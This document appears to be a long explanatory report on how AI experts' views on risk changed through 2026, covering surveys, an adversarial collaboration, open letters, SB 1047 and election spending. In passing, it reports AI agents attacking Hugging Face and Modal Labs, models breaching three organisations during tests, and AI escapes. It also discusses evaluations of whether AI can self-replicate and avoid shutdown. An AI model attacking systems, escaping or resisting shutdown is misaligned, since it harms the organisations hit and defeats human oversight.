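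These checks concern the 2023 result and do less to explain the difference between 2023 and 2024, because the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, which could have changed who answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

Each survey goes to a new sample, so a change in the field's average answer doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can detect such changes because it repeatedly questions the same panel, which includes AI scientists, company leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of prediction).

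*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. FRI's definition requires AI to outdo very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which is less than AI Impacts requires. Yet the FRI experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents had given more than a year before. Combining the two surveys into one series would therefore wrongly suggest that experts had come to expect AGI later.

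### Are the beliefs still bundled?

Many researchers who fear extinction from AI don't combine that fear with pessimism about AI in general and a desire to slow it down. AI Impacts found that 68 percent of the researchers it surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

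Seeing a serious risk from AI also did not always mean wanting to slow it down. In 2024 AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In the same survey, 51 percent put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10 percent or more. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace was in that 51 percent, a third of the group did not choose one. The share who preferred a much slower pace rose, however, from 5 percent to 9 percent.

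*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found clearer groups. It asked about safety concepts, common objections to AI safety and reactions to AI safety arguments. The answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters differed over how important AI safety is, but 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of those who saw AI as a tool must therefore have agreed, unless the second cluster made up most of the sample.

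The two surveys are compatible because they concern different beliefs. Field asked whether people will be able to control advanced AI, the question that divides the stereotypical camps. AI Impacts asked what may happen and what to do about it, and a person's view of control does less to determine those answers. For example, people who think AI will remain a tool may still fear what a dictator would do with it, and those who fear an uncontrollable agent may want their own country to build it first.

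Field also found that many experts didn't know specific safety concepts, so some members of the tool cluster may never have encountered the safety community's argument, while others may have rejected it. The clusters are evidence that experts' beliefs about control were correlated in 2025, but because Field surveyed people only once, they can't show whether the correlation was stronger or weaker before ChatGPT.

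### Misuse, power and misalignment in order

Three recent surveys allow a rough ranking of misuse, power concentration and misalignment. In 2024, AI Impacts asked which scenarios for the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people rate each risk anonymously, read others' reasoning and may then revise their answers. The experts also named their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports what they considered the main danger of the next ten years.

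| | Misuse | Power concentration | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024: deserves substantial or extreme concern | 69–72% (dangerous groups with powerful tools) | 69–72% (control by authoritarian regimes) | 46% |
| MIT, late 2025: among top three concerns | 26.8% (weapons and cyberattacks) | 23.5% | Not among the five most chosen |
| Cybernews, October 2026: main danger | 37.9% | 28.2% (with other economic and political effects) | Below 28.2% |

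The percentages come from different questions, so only the order within each row means much. Misalignment ranks last in every row. AI Impacts' respondents worried even more about false information, at 83 percent, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion, at 77 percent. Both concerns are closer to the ethics researchers' usual subjects than to the safety community's.

In December 2024, four months before the paper on AI-enabled coups, machine learning researchers were more worried about authoritarian control than about misaligned AI. When the safety community took up an interest in concentrated power, it was therefore moving towards a concern that was already common in the wider field.

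Experts can rank a danger low and still take it seriously. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended answer. A person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still think first of deepfakes, which are certain. The figures for catastrophe also depend on its definition. The MIT study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which helps explain why its experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause one by 2030.

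In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 percent of respondents wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause. This is weak evidence of a swing towards restraint, because the survey had only 103 respondents and asked a different question from the AI Impacts survey. It also took place a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when AI danger was constantly in the news. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 22.3 percent thought artificial general intelligence already existed, while 52.4 percent of the same group thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so little agreement on what the term means, forecasts of its arrival are hard to interpret.

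None of these surveys compares safety researchers with ethics researchers. Bo and colleagues' survey comes closest, but its sample came largely from a conference that the two camps share. The results of smaller polls can also depend on a few people. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely an AI catastrophe was before 2050, and the highest estimates, 60 to 80 percent, all came from three mathematics professors at one Swedish university. These colleagues may have persuaded one another, so their answers are weaker evidence than those of three people who had never met.

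### Twenty-two people study each other's reasons

Surveys record experts' conclusions but mostly leave out their reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute staff organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after a tournament the previous summer revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters. They recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. One of the researchers was Rose Hadshar, who later co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups.

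The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes weeks of discussion between a group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics. Afterwards, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

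The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point.

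A hypothetical example shows why good evidence may do so little to narrow the disagreement. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 20 percent might lower that to 18 if evaluators found no such ability by 2030, since the danger could still come later, and raise it to 26 if they did find it. A sceptic at 0.12 percent might rise to 1 percent after the same discovery. Both estimates would then be higher, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 points to 25.

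FRI checked several explanations for the remaining gap and found that the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030 and about how the world works in general. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted much stronger evidence before they would believe in something unprecedented, while the concerned group thought a machine more capable than people was itself a good reason to expect disaster. Misunderstanding accounted for little of the gap, because the participants could follow each other's arguments, and their disagreements about the next few years were too small to explain it.

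The two groups disagreed partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate for that period was about 30 percent, and the concerned group's was about 40 percent. But this question also counted a large fall in population and very low well-being as catastrophes, which may partly explain why the estimates were closer.

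Public debates between experts show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks several of them down into separate claims, including one between Yann LeCun and an opponent over whether people can keep advanced AI controllable. Neither side thought extinction would be acceptable. They disagreed about facts and consequences, such as whether society's record of developing countermeasures in time is relevant when a failure would be permanent. In a debate about AI companions, by contrast, the speakers disagreed about what human connection is, and forecasts couldn't settle that disagreement.

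*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the collaboration, treats it as a test of the method's limits. Unlike AI Impacts, FRI followed the same people throughout, so the lack of movement is good evidence about those 22 participants but weak evidence about experts in general. FRI chose them because they disagreed strongly, and was not looking for people with an estimate of 3 percent, who might have moved more easily. The participants also finished within three months of GPT-4's release, well before any AI agents broke out of a test.

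### Common ground between AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", which expects the large effects to take decades, appeared the same month. Three *AI 2027* authors later joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The two sides did not try to agree on a probability.

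Kapoor and his co-authors agreed on a good deal:

- AI's economic effects will be comparable to the internet's, even without a leap to superintelligence.
- AI may still fail at routine tasks in 2029, and where errors are intolerable it will remain unsuitable.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so developers cannot rely on a model's training alone to make it safe.
- AI should not control critical systems by itself.
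- Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits.
- Governments need the staff and knowledge to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should let AI improve itself without outside monitoring.
- Spreading useful AI through the economy is beneficial.

The joint article by Kokotajlo's side and Narayanan and Kapoor left open whether automated AI research will set off a rapid acceleration. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic". In it, Kokotajlo's side expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make all of Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that September that a middle ground was hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The joint article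 doesn't offer a middle ground, such as superintelligence in 2040. Both sides kept their forecasts and looked for policies that make sense under either, such as audits, which could reveal a system that is improving itself or a medical product that fails too often.

The forecasts still determine how much expense is justified. An expensive halt to AI research could be sensible if superintelligence is three years away, and wasteful if it is at least thirty years away. The agreement was also easier to reach because its terms are broad. "Transparency" might mean a yearly report or permanent on-site inspectors, and people who agree on the word may disagree about how much to spend on it. All five authors were also willing to publish with their opponents, so they are probably more conciliatory than others who share their views.

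In 2026 each side revised its position separately. After the Hugging Face attack, Narayanan and Kapoor began to treat control of AI agents as urgent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote that autumn that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 "after all", which implies that he had for a time expected it later. The two sides therefore came closer on how urgent control is, but their forecasts remained far apart.

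Mother Jones also quotes Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had a median three decades away. In 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Her remark isn't a forecast, but comparing two statements from the same person gives better evidence of a changed mind than comparing averages from different samples. However, the magazine reports that most of the safety community thinks the most extreme risks are a few years away, after previously thinking they were a decade away.

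Much of the new alarm came from a report that the evaluation group METR published on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was advancing there very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. This finding bears directly on the question that the joint article left open. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that publishing it could help competitors. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Both sides had called for transparency a year earlier, and it would also help to resolve their disagreement over forecasts.

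## Open letters and joint campaigns

Kokotajlo's side and Narayanan and Kapoor had to agree on every line of their joint article. People who sign an open letter only have to accept someone else's text, so letters attract many more people but reveal less about each of them.

A signature is direct evidence of joint action, but how much it shows about the signer's beliefs depends on the text. Someone who signs a statement that a danger exists has endorsed that belief, but a call for a law commits its signers only to the law, which they may want for reasons other signers reject.

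| | What it asked for | Notable supporters | Notable critics or absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, with no specific measure | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton | Yann LeCun, Meta |
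| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Hinton, Bengio | Heads of the leading American AI companies |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to develop ways of slowing AI | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | Google and Meta gave no endorsement at launch |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Outside evaluators and coordinated pacing | Altman, Hassabis, Musk | Mark Zuckerberg |

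### The pause letter and the researchers it cited

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The institute gave several reasons, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, and a signer needed to share only one of them. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

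The open letter calling for a pause on AI development initially had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Musk, Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies (Fortune, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that some early signatures were false, including those of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute behind the letter then began verifying new signers.

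The letter's references begin with "Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. She and her three co-authors answered within days in a statement from her DAIR Institute (2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide AI's future. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do, encourages people to trust it, and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce, and they wanted artists, gig workers and migrants at automated borders to have a say.

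One co-author, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also quotes her as saying that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The four overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI. One of the neglected harms they listed was the spread of synthetic media, yet they had just welcomed the letter's proposal to label it. They were right that the institute left out exploited workers and the taking of people's data. The two sides wanted some of the same laws but still would not sign together, so signatures don't reliably show who agrees. Bristow and colleagues say this exchange brought the tension between AI ethics and AI safety to wider attention.

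That October, the institute tried to answer the complaint by publishing a letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice. They asked for three American policies to deal with both present harms and emerging threats.

### A sentence without a demand

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center avoided the argument over remedies by not proposing any. It wanted to make it easier for people to voice fears of extinction from AI and to see how many others shared them.

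The Center for AI Safety also checked signers' identities more carefully. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff confirmed each signer by email or personal contact. The Decoder noted that LeCun and Meta were missing, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Hinton had already left Google when he signed, so a commercial motive can't explain his signature. Even if the executives had such a motive, that wouldn't show they were insincere.

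Of the five statements, this is the best evidence of a shared belief, but signatories had to agree on little. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent could both call reducing that risk a global priority. The centre named no remedy, so the executives could sign without changing how they worked.

### A ban with many reasons

The Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter text on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists worries ranging from people losing their economic role to human extinction.

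Besides Bannon and Rice, the signers included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, an adviser to the Pope, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that no previous open letter on AI safety had a broader group of signers.

Some supporters of a prohibition explained their reasons in a press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about extinction and pointed out that the developers themselves consider it a significant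 possibility.

They also understood the demand differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi interpreted the prohibition as temporary. Since nobody specified who would decide when scientists agree, someone who expects superintelligence in ten years and someone who never wants it could both sign. The statement therefore marks only a shared demand, parts of which are undefined.

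The number of signatures is uncertain too. One of the institute's pages lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another lists 134,015. The institute may have made the two counts on different dates or combined petitions differently.

### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for four days and hit a second company, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

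On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

The demand was older than the Hugging Face attack. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. The statement never mentions the attack, although the timing makes the attack look like the cause and certainly gave the statement a bigger audience.

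The attack's effect on Altman is easier to see. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, and quotes him calling the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development while society prepared. He had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, so the attack probably changed his view of how to respond to the danger more than how serious he thought it was.

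More than 1,100 people had signed on the day of publication. An archived copy of the statement's page from the next day showed 1,171 signers, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure that same day. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 for 2 August. Most signers had therefore signed by launch day, after employees had circulated the text privately, and five days of heavy publicity added only about 200. The share of the workforce that agreed can't be determined without knowing how many people were asked.

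Who signed matters more than how many did. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement as companies. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Gold's headline overstates the request, because the employees asked for the means to slow down later if that became necessary. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this distinction made the statement successful. He says the drafters avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and left out the full extent of the existential danger, so people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks". He also concludes that many employees at the leading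 laboratories are terrified, but the signatures can't support that if, as he says, people could sign without sharing his fears.

Their comments show how much they differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, cared about the liberties of the free world. Dawn Song of Meta was concerned about cyberattacks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

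Schulman also thought the statement would create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. How much this helps depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so each company may keep racing even if it sincerely wants both to slow down. A joint statement doesn't change that, so the companies need an agreement with penalties.

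Now suppose that racing alone scores only 2, because the winner also has to live with whatever it built. Slowing down is then the best choice for a company that trusts its rival to do the same, and a public statement can help build that trust. Hassabis described this second kind of preference in January when he said he would advocate a pause if the others followed.

Employees had used the same reasoning earlier in the year, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, when hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

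Signing was probably less risky in July 2026 than nine months earlier. Tegmark's contact at an AI company had kept quiet in 2025 for fear of losing their career, but OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed in July were agreeing with a position their employers endorsed. The text was also milder. More signatures from inside the companies are therefore poor evidence that more of their staff had become worried.

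The agreement covered only one question. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign that month's industry letter supporting open models. Amodei warned that criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though Anthropic denied ever wanting a ban on open models.

### Amodei's essay and four replies

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Townhall quotes him telling industry leaders that they "owe it to humanity to try" to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarises the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators, then coordinate the industry's pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

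The essay had no signature list, so the other executives responded in their own words. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. He had founded his own AI company after signing the pause letter, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Hassabis, who had already proposed an international body to set standards for new models, backed the call for a slowdown. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

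These men and their companies had taken much the same sides over the letters of 2023, so the replies are weak evidence that their beliefs about the danger had changed. They did change which remedy they would support in public, but only the promise to admit evaluators placed an immediate burden on them.

The White House Accord followed at the end of September. About a month later, researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote that voluntary promises were not enough. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that they wanted the most advanced models to be isolated from outside networks at first and a new institution to set standards and keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun declined to sign. He blamed the recent escapes mainly on engineering mistakes and saw no existential threat in them. Engineering mistakes are also a good reason to isolate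 models and record incidents, so he seems to have objected to the beliefs he associated with the letter rather than to everything in it.

Meta's position became less clear in November, when its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry would probably have to take "meaningfully different actions" to keep people in control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari quickly responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, neither of which appears in the passages quoted from Wang. Wang joined Meta only in 2025, so his statement does not show that the people who kept Meta off the list in 2023 had changed their minds, and neither does Zhao's signature in July.

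### Sanders, Bannon and the "pro-human" coalition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at the same event on 15 September 2026, the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) says Bannon took the stage directly after Sanders, in front of nearly 300 people. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, supports AI tools that people can control, though Townhall called the event an "anti-AI confab".

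Sanders and Bannon agreed about the industry more than about the technology. Sanders feared that AI would escape human control, and complained that profit-driven executives were making the decisions. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and promised that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Their demands on China conflicted. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. Shutting out Chinese scientists and companies would make a joint pause hard to verify.

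In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist writes that an article by Sanders on lost jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies matched his own fears almost point for point. But he is reluctant to call for new regulation, and suspects that he and Sanders would quickly disagree about solutions. No open letter would record their agreement, because they have no shared demand.

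The coalition behind the assembly has a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters wrote it in a series of workshops and approved it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's (2026) *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Its 33 principles include the ban on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, legal liability for developers and protection for children. Endorsers range from trade unions and the conservative Institute for Family Studies to ControlAI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. One endorser, Project Liberty Institute, said that it supported the "animating vision" but that some of the provisions on liability still needed work.

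The declaration addresses much of the criticism in the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement, which objected to concentrated power and exaggerated claims about AI. It has a section on concentrated power and requires companies to describe their AI systems honestly. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and gives people rights over data used in training. But none of its 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, the central worry of ethics researchers in 2022, or the contractors who filter a chatbot's worst outputs. A coalition that includes both Bannon and progressive groups may have found those subjects hard to agree on.

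Meredith Whittaker endorsed the declaration, although she had called existential risk a "ghost story". Hers is the most striking signature from an ethics researcher in this debate, because the text includes a prohibition that safety advocates had campaigned for. But she has spent years criticising corporate power over AI, and could support most of the principles without believing that AI poses an existential risk. Her signature is good evidence that she will now act alongside the safety community, but it is almost no evidence that she shares its fears.

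The pause letter cited Laura Weidinger's 2021 work on the social harms of language models. In 2026 Weidinger, who works at Google, signed "Pacing the Frontier". She objected to "a mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, a reason many ethics researchers could accept. Someone concerned with social harms in 2021 could have made the same objection then, so her signature doesn't show that her views had changed.

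Gebru and Bender continued to reject talk of superintelligence in their later writings, but Alondra Nelson, who had questioned whose terms define AI safety, worked with the other side. She and Bengio sponsored an international declaration on AI as a "global public good", and someone from the Center for AI Safety signed it, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. Officials from Alibaba and IBM also signed. The declaration mentions fairness, along with human rights, privacy and dignity, but in terms so general that a company could sign it without changing a product.

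## Votes, campaign money and the 2026 US elections

People give up very little by signing a declaration. A legislator who votes on a bill may lose donors or voters over it, and someone who gives $25 million to a campaign can't spend that money on anything else. Votes and campaign money are therefore better evidence than signatures of what people will make sacrifices for, though they rarely show why.

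### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024, California's SB 1047 made the camps take sides on a specific bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and be able to shut them down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers if a model helped cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it as a modest precaution against severe harm. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it.

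OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm a16z opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI, and that a state law would drive engineers and companies out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers might stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after legislators softened it, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

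Party affiliation did little to predict who supported the California bill. Nancy Pelosi opposed it even though a fellow Democrat had written it, while Musk, who was backing Trump for president, wanted it to pass. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already split over regulation, and two years later people at both companies were funding rival election campaigns.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress put a clause in the budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Overriding state rules this way is called *preemption*. The Israeli news site ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), retelling a Politico investigation, traces the clause to the technology companies' influence in the Trump administration and calls it the turning point that roused the companies' opponents.

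The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium clause. Gage notes that the amendment had two Democratic sponsors, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and two Republican ones, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins. More than 290 state lawmakers had already opposed preemption. Opponents of the moratorium included Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, as well as Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. They could oppose it without agreeing about AI. Greene, for example, objected that the clause violated states' rights.

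The margin also makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium, but he voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn failed. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the moratorium's backers were soon planning a new version. A separate attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill followed, and in December Trump issued his order against state AI laws. The vote is good evidence that left and right could act together against the industry, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

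### Two networks of super PACs

A month after that vote, investors and OpenAI's president set up a network of *super PACs* to influence the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A rival network with ties to Anthropic appeared a few months later.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
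|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers also gave to its super PACs |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Aim | Light rules, in one national law that overrides the states | Binding rules for frontier developers, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |

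Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake raised a huge fund for the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Politicians who see a colleague lose this way may drop a bill before anyone spends money against them.

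Public First copied the structure to counter it. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Sledge reports that Anthropic made its gift on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. So the $40 million shouldn't be added to the network's campaign spending, although a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs makes it easier to raise campaign money elsewhere.

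OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, while some of the company's employees funded groups on the other side. Staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave to Dream NYC, one of Public First's allies. By September, an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000 was the largest single donor to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded to oppose networks like Leading the Future.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Far less than that reached voters as advertising. Money also moves between committees before it is spent, so adding these transfers to the receiving committees' spending counts the same dollars twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* describes Leading the Future's federal filing for the period up to 14 October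 2026. The main committee had paid out $52.2 million, including $47 million to other committees, and had bought no election advertising itself.

### The Bores primary

The largest contest between the networks was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. The act requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. An early advertisement against Bores, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

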